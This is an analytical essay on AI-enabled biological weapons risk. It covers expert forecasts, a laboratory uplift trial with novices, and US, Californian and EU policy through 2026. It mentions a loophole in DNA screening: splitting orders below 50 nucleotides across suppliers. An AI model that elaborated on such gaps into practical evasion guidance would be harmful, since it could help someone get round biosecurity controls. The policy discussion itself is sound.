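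The experts' other answers make it doubtful that they now put the risk at 1.5%, even though the condition they attached to that figure has come true. A world in which half of non-experts can make influenza virus is much more dangerous than one in which a model does well on a test, yet the median expert gave it a slightly lower risk. The difference may be noise. But the experts were also imagining a test result in early 2026 that they did not expect until after 2030, and they may have taken it as a sign that AI was advancing rapidly in every way. If so, the 1.5% reflects the risk from that wider progress more than the effect of the test score.

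The institute's second survey, which Parry and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. Its respondents answered after o3 had passed the threshold, and their question was broader because it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the second panel had a larger share of generalist forecasters and AI companies had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. Still, the fivefold increase that the first panel had predicted did not appear.

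No one can check a figure like 0.3% against events, because an epidemic with that annual probability would happen about once every 330 years. The respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter of the second panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

Earlier forecasts of terrorism offer little help in choosing between such numbers. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Neither an attack nor the absence of one could have shown that single forecast to be wrong. Righetti also cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism who used similar models and reached opposite conclusions.

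### Predicting the laboratory trial

The second survey is more useful because the outcomes of most of its predictions were known within months. Before the Active Site trial's results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of beginners would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
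|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Hong and colleagues had also been too optimistic when they planned the trial.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the error about LLMs. If the true success rate with LLMs were 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed only about 0.4% of the time. The forecast for the internet group was more reasonable, because with a true rate of 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time.

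Parry and colleagues rank the superforecasters first and the virologists last, although none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the question. The virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, perhaps because the work had become routine to them, but they may have come closest on how much LLMs would help. Going by the medians, they expected LLMs to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial also estimated a gain of about a third for the core tasks.

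The result only slightly changed respondents' estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Three months after the first round, 65 of them answered again, knowing the outcome. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable because the question also covered accidental laboratory releases, which have little to do with whether a chatbot can teach a beginner.

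A different result would have changed the forecasts more. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the LLM group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, respondents put the risk at 0.7%. They thought a fivefold higher success rate in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, which is a modest increase if beginners are the main concern.

The forecasters did not expect such a gain soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the LLM group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The trial's records give some indication of what better advice might achieve. Of the fourteen LLM users who produced the virus, ten failed only at cloning. If all fourteen had managed the cloning, 18% of the group would have completed the core tasks. If the fourteen had succeeded at cloning only as often as the people Rodriguez and colleagues identified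 as having a workable plan, the figure would have been about 8%. The 7% forecast is therefore plausible, but it makes little allowance for models that give much better advice.

The forecasters also agreed more closely than the evidence warrants. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Respondents had seen one another's forecasts before answering again, so copying may explain some of the agreement.

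### Why did the errors go in opposite directions?

Forecasters in the first survey underestimated how well models would do on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. A test score depends only on the model, so it can rise as soon as a company releases a better one, but a laboratory result also depends on the user. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site compares this to the difference between memorising a driver's manual and driving.

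The need to succeed at all three tasks made the second error worse. The share of people who complete all three can't exceed the share who complete the hardest one. For 27% of LLM users to finish the whole set, at least 27% had to succeed at cloning, and only 16% did. If the tasks were equally hard and success at each was independent, each would have needed a success rate of about 65%. The LLM group slightly exceeded that in cell culture but fell far short in the other two tasks. People who judge a long procedure by its easier parts will overestimate how many beginners finish it.

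Forecasters make this kind of error outside AI too. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that they tend to overestimate the effects of treatments that social scientists test. By the time of the second survey, models were beating virologists on tests, and respondents who had learned that they had underrated AI may then have expected too much of it in the laboratory. Neither survey tested this explanation.

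The two errors partly cancel out in an estimate of danger. Someone who expects high scores later than they arrive, but overestimates the practical help that high scores bring, could by accident make a sensible estimate of the risk in a given year. When the scores arrive earlier than expected, that person will raise their estimate too much unless they also correct their view of what the scores mean.

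### From a trend to a risk

Extrapolation is good evidence when people have measured the same thing several times, its causes are likely to continue, and they know how it relates to the outcome they care about. Amodei's case in 2023 largely met the first two conditions. He had studied the steady improvement of AI since 2018, and the growth in chips and better training methods seemed likely to continue. To show how quickly expectations became outdated, he told senators that two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI might tell a good joke.

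He had much less evidence on the third, since a trend in computing power does not show which abilities will improve first. The joke example does not provide that evidence, because it involved an ability that models already had. A list of past surprises also leaves out abilities that people expected but models still lack.

Researchers have too little data to identify a trend in how much AI helps people in the laboratory. They have one large trial and a pilot with ten volunteers, both using models from before the end of 2025, so the forecasts for 2026 and 2030 are judgements made with only one reliable data point. A single trial may also miss gains that come later from the same model. Righetti, one of the large trial's senior authors, warns in a post for METR (2026) that users may be slow to learn how to get the best from a model, and that others may need months to build tools that make it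 more useful.

In the earlier report, Righetti set out the steps needed to get from a test result to an estimate of risk, using a model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model starts with how many people have the relevant training, then estimates how many of them could make a virus, could avoid being stopped and would want to try. Finally, it estimates how often an attempt would cause an epidemic and how many people would die. Righetti estimates that if AI enabled an additional 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them produce satisfactory plans of attack, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1%.

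Those figures are very uncertain. The 90% range for the risk without AI runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, so its upper end is higher than the central estimate with AI. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Part of the increase comes from assuming that people without doctorates in laboratory biology would be twice as likely to try once AI could help them. That is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

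Such a model is useful because each number can be revised separately as new evidence arrives. In the Active Site trial, the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of 10 percentage points on tasks that were easier than making influenza virus. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore did not meet Righetti's condition for beginners with eight weeks to work, however well the models scored on written tests. The trial did not measure how many people would want to try.

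The weakest link tested so far is between a good answer and a successful experiment. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that critics exaggerate how hard it is to get from one to the other. They estimate that beginners can learn manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks without it, that carrying out a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and that only diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. They also argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which high-school students and amateurs already learn.

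The trial fits their timetable fairly well. After eight weeks without a teacher, most of the internet group could pipette accurately and keep cells alive, though few had completed the longer procedures. But if their argument is right and beginners can learn basic laboratory skills from courses and videos, the danger from untrained people is greater than sceptics think, and LLMs account for less of it.

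The next step, from being able to attack to attempting it, is even less certain because nobody has measured how often it happens. Amodei's forecast did not depend on this step, since he predicted only what people would be technically able to do. Anyone who used his forecast to estimate the number of attacks also had to assume how often capable people would attempt one.

### What could the forecasts support in 2023?

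Officials had none of these surveys or trials when they acted in 2023. The largest structured exercise available was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people, half superforecasters and half subject experts, debated 59 questions about long-term threats to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's estimates of biological catastrophe as "probably the best that currently exist in the world". But a government cannot work out from an estimate of the total danger how much of it comes from chatbots.

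Officials had mainly Amodei's extrapolation to go on for that question. It gave them good reason to expect that models would know far more biology by 2025 or 2026, so anyone who wanted tests ready by then needed to start building them. But it offered little reason to assume that untrained people could use the knowledge. Anthropic could have strengthened the forecast by naming a test score it expected its models to reach by a certain date. Senators could then have checked the models' progress a year later.

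Asking more specialists might not have helped officials much. In 2025, most of those in the first survey still expected models to need at least five more years to match the best virologists. Similar people polled in 2023 would probably have said that models were far from having that knowledge. If the virologists in the second survey are any guide, they would also have greatly underestimated how hard the laboratory work would be for a beginner who had the knowledge.

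## Did policy change when the evidence changed?

If policy attention followed the evidence, it should have eased after January 2024, when the RAND and OpenAI experiments found no significant uplift from chatbots. It should have risen again from spring 2025, when models began to outscore virologists on practical questions. Some attention should also have moved to AI risks with better evidence of harm, such as cyberattacks.

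Governments could have eased their policies and still kept testing models. They had good reason to keep testing, because the experiments of early 2024 were too small to show that chatbots were harmless. But the results did not support new binding rules that assumed chatbots were dangerous. Policies take months to write, so a short delay is weak evidence that officials were ignoring the research.

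These were the main steps from 2024 to 2026:

| Date | Measure | Main effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | US framework on DNA orders | Federally funded scientists must buy from sellers that screen | Managing the risks of AI in biology |
| September 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | No safety duties for developers of the largest models | Too little empirical analysis behind the bill |
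| October 2024 | US national security memorandum | Agencies must test AI models and plan further tests | Biological risks that "could emerge" from AI |
| January 2025 | Repeal of the 2023 executive order | Developers' reporting duties end | The order was harmful as a whole |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Pause on some pathogen research, new screening policy within 90 days | Dangers of laboratory research |
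| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Recommends stricter screening and more testing | AI could open new routes to pathogens |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Signatories assess biological and other severe risks | Duties already in the EU AI Act |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Advice from an expert group |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government review of models with strong cyber abilities | AI as a means of cyberattack |
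| July 2026 | US policy on high-risk research | Limits on making dangerous agents, including AI-designed ones | Some research is too risky |
| November 2026 | US policy on DNA orders | Federally funded scientists must buy from certified sellers | AI and biology are converging |

### No easing in 2024

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, three months after the two experiments. OSTP asked sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders, and presented the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two stages. From April 2025, sellers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). From October 2026, they would check sequences of at least 50 nucleotides and look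 for short pieces that a buyer could join into something dangerous.

The 2023 order had commissioned the screening framework before the null results appeared, and the case for screening did not depend on chatbots, so the framework does not show that officials ignored those results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that, as of late 2024, AI models did not meaningfully add to the risk. Yet the commission also made recommendations on screening, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts them among the sources of the policy's momentum.

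Some members of Congress kept warning about AI itself. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King wrote in a 2024 framework on extreme risks that advanced AI "could one day" help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons (quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). This claim was about later models, so the null results were no reason to drop it.

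In October President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which the 2023 order had also called for. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists the memorandum's requirements. The US AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. It also had to tell developers how to measure such abilities. Other agencies had to plan classified tests, and the Department of Energy had to set up a pilot programme with facilities to run them. Several provisions concerned design tools, which the experiments of early 2024 had not covered.

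The memorandum gave biology more attention than before, but nearly all of that attention went to inquiry, which suited the evidence at the time. Two months later, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research and found that it did not support the popular concern. They also called for better experiments, with clear controls and realistic conditions. They advised governments not to mandate assessments that lacked scientific rigour, and the memorandum had left testing voluntary for companies.

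California came closer to imposing a heavy obligation. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against critical harms, including mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not informed by any empirical analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading. He also argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

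Newsom did not mention the uplift experiments, and several AI companies and prominent Democrats had opposed the bill, so the evidence may not have determined his decision. Still, it was the clearest case in 2024 of an official rejecting a binding rule partly for lack of evidence. The only new federal obligation that year concerned purchases of DNA.

### Stronger evidence, fewer officials

Federal attention fell at the start of 2025, as the evidence of danger grew stronger. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This ended the reporting requirements for very large models and for smaller ones trained on biological data. That same month, the *International AI Safety Report* said that evidence of biological risk had grown since May 2024, because general-purpose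 models had done substantially better on tests of biological weapons expertise.

Trump had campaigned on scrapping the whole order, which also dealt with discrimination, jobs and privacy, so the repeal was not a response to that evidence. But nothing replaced the order's biological provisions, and the new administration also cut the White House's biosecurity team, which had about 30 people at the end of Biden's term. At times in the following months, nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

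The administration's first major biological measure came on 5 May 2025, within weeks of the news that OpenAI's o3 had outscored most virologists. Executive Order 14292 required a pause in "gain-of-function" research, which changes features of pathogens such as how easily they spread. It also called for stronger DNA screening. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, welcomed the screening provisions but feared that a vaguely defined pause could halt large areas of useful research. The order was mainly about laboratory work on pathogens, a subject of fierce political argument since the Covid-19 pandemic, so its content does not fit a response to the o3 result, even though its timing would.

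The order also left the rules for DNA screening unsettled. The first stage of the 2024 framework was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace it. He also wanted screening to cover privately funded work, which makes up an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. In July the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) of "policy whiplash between administrations", because sellers have less reason to invest in screening if the rules keep changing. The deadline passed in early August, and no replacement appeared for another 15 months.

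The AI Action Plan of July 2025 did treat biological risk as part of AI policy. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the plan would require institutions with federal research funding to buy from sellers with robust screening, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on sellers' word. Sellers would share data to help identify malicious customers, which could expose someone who split a dangerous order among several companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would test leading models for national security risks.

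The plan was a list of recommendations, and the screening policy central to its biosecurity chapter was due within days but was not released. The plan is therefore weaker evidence of renewed attention after the spring's test results than it seems.

### California and the European Union

The rules that did bind AI developers came from California. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on the most advanced models. In their final report in June 2025, they wrote that even since their March draft, evidence had grown that these models add to the risk of novices using biological and similar weapons. Newsom signed the binding rules into law as SB 53 that September.

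SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with biological weapons, and report critical incidents to the state. The executive order that Trump had rescinded eight months earlier used the same computing threshold.

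Of all the measures since 2023, SB 53 most plausibly followed the evidence. The governor rejected SB 1047 as poorly grounded, commissioned advice, and signed SB 53 after his advisers reported that the evidence had grown. The better evidence made SB 53 easier to sign, but so did its lighter burden. It was much milder than SB 1047, and many companies that had fought the earlier bill could accept it.

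Events had less influence on the European Union's timetable. Its AI Act of 2024 created separate duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a code of practice followed in July 2025 to show developers how to comply. Signatories must always assess the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code came out three months after the o3 result, but legislators had scheduled it long before.

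The Act matters because it has few equivalents. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer and found that only the EU placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. They also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that repeated delays and political pressure have left the Act faltering.

### Why cyber came first

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which dealt with cyberattacks and was the most detailed US measure on the dangers of advanced AI since the repeal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order required agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

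The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined its category of powerful models much more broadly than the 2026 order. It gave three examples of dangerous ability: first helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then cyberattacks and evading human control. The 2026 order counts only cyber ability. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called this focus understandable, but wanted the government to consider biological and other abilities too, so that it would see those dangers before they materialised.

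The evidence on cyberattacks was better by then. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that by July 2026 the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. No attacker was known to have used AI for a biological weapon. In this respect policy met the test, because it moved towards the risk with the better-documented harm.

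Cyber risk is also much easier to demonstrate than biological risk. A model can attack a computer by itself, and researchers can find out within hours whether it succeeded. A realistic demonstration in biology would mean making a dangerous pathogen. A government that waits for a demonstration will therefore tend to act on cyberattacks first, even if the biological danger is greater.

The federal government has placed so few duties on AI developers over biology, and the cyber order also suggests that this has more to do with the administration's general preference for voluntary arrangements than with weak evidence. If weak evidence were the main reason, the government would likely have been stricter about cyberattacks, where it had documented incidents, but it made review voluntary there too.

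### The policies of July and November 2026

Biological risks became prominent again that summer. The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI gave several briefings on them to the White House and half a dozen agencies. A White House official said the administration had been developing policy for more than a year. Two policies followed from the May 2025 order.

The first, in July, restricts high-risk life sciences research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an article in which Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, set out the policy's principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for doing so. None of these principles is a finding about AI. The policy applies when scientists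 plan to make a dangerous agent that came out of computer-based research, according to the Congressional Research Service. But it does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of design software, unless an entity of concern (such as a hostile country) takes part.

This puts the limit at the point where a design becomes a physical organism, which is sensible because the National Academies found that someone still has to make and test a design before it can do harm. But it leaves the most capable design tools without a federal rule of their own. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that in August 2026 RAND recommended protecting such tools and the data behind them, although its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

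The overdue policy on DNA orders came out on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone with federal life-science funding must use certified suppliers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them. Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

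These terms are much stronger than those of 2024, when sellers largely attested to their own compliance. Under the old timetable, sellers would have started checking 50-nucleotide sequences on 13 October 2026, while the new policy takes full effect in October 2027. The change of approach therefore improved enforcement but added about a year's delay, assuming the old framework would have run on schedule.

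Experts welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese digest of coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a buyer could order pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, and that scientists can alter existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

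### What anyone has counted

A count of how often biological risk comes up in AI bills, hearings and policy documents would measure its prominence better than a list of major events. No such count appears to exist. The closest is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI model to score 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 on 24 kinds of AI risk. But it puts biological weapons in the same category as cyberattacks and other weapons, so its scores cannot show whether attention shifted between them.

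A mention of a risk may not reflect any real change in policy. They found that for nearly every kind of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described specific measures in any detail. The collection also includes bills that never became law.

Mehta and Hopkins counted something narrower, federal actions on DNA screening. They found three between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Sorting their list by year gives this pattern:

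| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal actions on DNA screening | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

The remaining action is a Senate bill from January 2026. Activity was highest in 2024, the year of the null results, and fell by more than half in 2025, when models overtook virologists. This is the opposite of what the test predicts. The list omits the October 2024 memorandum and the AI Action Plan, which both dealt with screening. Including them gives eight actions for 2024 and four for 2025, which is a similar pattern.

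These numbers are weak evidence because they are small and a letter from a member of Congress counts as much as an executive order. They also measure interest in DNA screening, which people also support for reasons unrelated to AI. The increase began in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so alarm about chatbots cannot have started it.

### Attention without a law

By November 2026, after three years of hearings, plans and orders, Congress had still passed no law giving the federal government broad authority over AI or its use in biology, according to the Congressional Research Service. Among federal biosafety and biosecurity rules, only those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers listed pathogens and toxins, had enforceable legal penalties of their own. The new DNA policy applies to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to the developers of AI models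 or design tools.

A US developer that released a model without testing it for biological risk would therefore not break any federal law written to require such testing. It might have to justify this to regulators in California or the EU, and it would break any published promise it had made to test.

The DNA policy also has a large gap, because it does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who receive no federal money. Under the policy, agencies should apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend the screening requirement to the whole market, but neither had become law by the time the policy came out.

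How often US officials discuss biological risk from AI is a poor guide to what they require. The risk has featured in nearly every major US statement on AI since 2023, but the binding federal rules have applied almost entirely to laboratories and DNA purchases. Those rules are worth having, but they would be much the same if LLMs had never been trained on virology.

### Elections, deadlines and willing industries

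Changes of government explain the largest swings in federal policy better than research does. The January 2025 repeal followed an election and took effect while the evidence of danger was growing. The cuts to the biosecurity team came with the same change of government. In much of the activity in 2024 and 2026, officials were carrying out instructions that a president had given six to eighteen months earlier. Johns Hopkins, NTI and the Congressional Research Service describe general concerns and deadlines in their accounts of these federal measures, but name no uplift study that any of the measures was based on. Officials may still have been acting on classified tests or private briefings.

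Dramatic events have also changed policy more reliably than gradual findings. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe US screening as a series of reactive steps that began after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. In spring 2026, the White House reopened the pandemic preparedness office it had closed. It did so after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, not in response to any published test score.

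DNA screening also advanced because few powerful groups opposed it. Mehta and Hopkins call it rare for an industry to support its own regulation, as the large DNA companies do. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The request was easy for the AI companies to make because the duties would fall on the manufacturers, but the manufacturers signed it too.

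Even that support has not yet produced a law. The November policy rests on executive authority, like the 2023 order, so a later president could withdraw it just as quickly.

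## Can it be right to act before the evidence is in?

Governments took their main steps on AI and biological weapons before anyone had measured how much AI helps an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that early measures can also do harm and be hard to remove.

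The argument for acting early has four premises:

1. A biological attack could do enormous harm.
2. AI improves faster than researchers can study it.
3. Safeguards take a long time to build.
4. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them.

The conclusion is that some action should come before proof.

### How large could the harm be?

Natural disease gives some idea of how many people a biological attack could kill. Covid-19 killed about 15 million people, and the average epidemic in one historical dataset killed about 300,000, according to figures that Righetti cites. But a count of terrorist biological attacks from 1970 to 2019, which Righetti also cites, found nine deaths in total.

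Acting can be justified even without a precedent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy can rest on prediction as well as on harm that has already happened. Its example is that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. The principle is right, but prediction is harder here than in the example, because physicists understand nuclear explosions very well, while researchers disagree about the step from an AI model's advice to a working pathogen. The first premise is true, but it concerns only how bad a successful attack could be, not how much likelier AI makes one.

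### Do studies come too late?

Large studies do lag behind new models. OpenAI's o3 was outscoring virologists by April 2025, but the results of the laboratory trial that tested it with beginners came out ten months later, after companies had released newer models.

Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers who tested how much AI helps with actual weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons. Some evidence may therefore never be gathered, and a government that insisted on direct proof might have to wait for an attack.

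This is a reason not to wait for conclusive evidence, but it doesn't excuse failing to collect evidence that is quick to get. OpenAI's planning study took each participant at most five hours. Even with the rapid pace of AI progress, the researchers who ran the MIT exercise and the hackathon in 2023 could have added a group with only a search engine.

### Can safeguards wait?

In a post for METR, Righetti estimates that the filters companies now use to block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Bengio and colleagues think that securing hardware supply chains and buildings to protect a model's weights from theft would probably take years, and major legislation usually takes years too.

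These delays are a good reason to start building safeguards early, but a weaker reason to apply every restriction early, because a company can develop a filter, test it on real traffic and decide later how strict to make it.

The developer of an open model cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded, whereas the owner of a closed model can tighten its safeguards overnight. Many biological design tools are already open. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that judged 23% of the best-performing tools to have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

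For LLMs, however, there is usually some warning. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so tests on closed models can show what open models will soon be able to do. But a trial that takes ten months to report uses up most of that time.

Small increases in risk can also add up. The developer of an open model can often say truthfully that it adds little to the risk from models already available. But if ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 10%, the risk would end up at 2.6 times its starting level. A regulator would have to compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous release.

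### Rules that produce evidence

The four premises hold up reasonably well, but "some action" could mean anything from a study to a ban. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, for example, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

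They list 15 measures of this kind, including a register of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI institute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still calls on policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers.

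Casper and colleagues also fear that calls for evidence will become an excuse for delay, as they did for tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The warning is fair, but the comparison is imperfect because tobacco companies cast doubt on evidence of deaths that were already happening. AI companies have also had commercial reasons to exaggerate the biological danger, not only to play it down, since alarm about open models can help companies that sell closed ones.

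Their main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which came out five days before California's governor vetoed SB 1047. It says that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues object that its milestones are too vague to act on, and that it did not disclose five of its seventeen authors' ties to companies. The complaint about disclosure is fair. But the two groups are closer on what to do next than the argument suggests. The 2024 paper also favours process measures: transparency requirements, reports of harm, an early-warning system and, it suggests more tentatively, a register of capable models.

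The call's most useful proposal is a blueprint that pairs policy responses with possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific ability. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

Casper and colleagues underestimate the burden of process rules. They reasonably treat the burden of registration as negligible, but some of their other measures would be harder to comply with. One would require developers to monitor and report how people use their models. The developer of an open model cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines, so a strict version of that duty would amount to a ban on open models.

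### The case for waiting

Opponents of early action can accept that some danger exists and still argue that a restriction's drawbacks are certain and immediate, while its benefits depend on a threat that nobody has measured.

Restrictions would do the most harm if they applied to open models. Bengio and colleagues write that these models let researchers without much money study AI, let developers adapt them to minority languages, and let users keep sensitive data private by running them on their own devices. Outsiders can also inspect them and find flaws that the developer missed. ITIF called a ban on open LLMs a "severe overreaction" for similar reasons. Restrictions on biology could also slow work on vaccines and treatments, which protect people from both natural outbreaks and attacks.

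In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to show that early design choices persist long after their risks become clear, and they conclude that governments should think about safety early. The same history is a reason to write early rules carefully, because a badly designed rule can persist too. Several governments, for example, have tied duties to the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since learned to improve results by letting models do more computing when they answer, and these rules do not count that computing.

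Time spent on a hypothetical pandemic also leaves officials less time for harms that people already suffer, such as AI-assisted scams and sexual images made without their consent. Casper and colleagues partly answer this concern, because their 15 measures do not depend on any particular risk. Unlike a ban designed around biological weapons, a register of models or a system for reporting incidents would help with fraud and cyberattacks even if the biological danger never materialized.

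### What would each measure have to achieve?

How much these costs matter depends on the size of the risk. In the first of the two forecasting surveys from 2025, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs matched a top team of virologists on a written test. Multiplying that increase of 1.2 percentage points by 100,000 deaths gives at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. If the true increase were a tenth as large, from 0.3% to 0.42%, the minimum would be 120.

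Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, a figure from a US government agency. Dividing the cost of a measure by that amount gives the number of deaths it would have to prevent each year to justify its cost. The cost of the study in the table is about what the 2025 laboratory trial cost, and the other two costs are invented.

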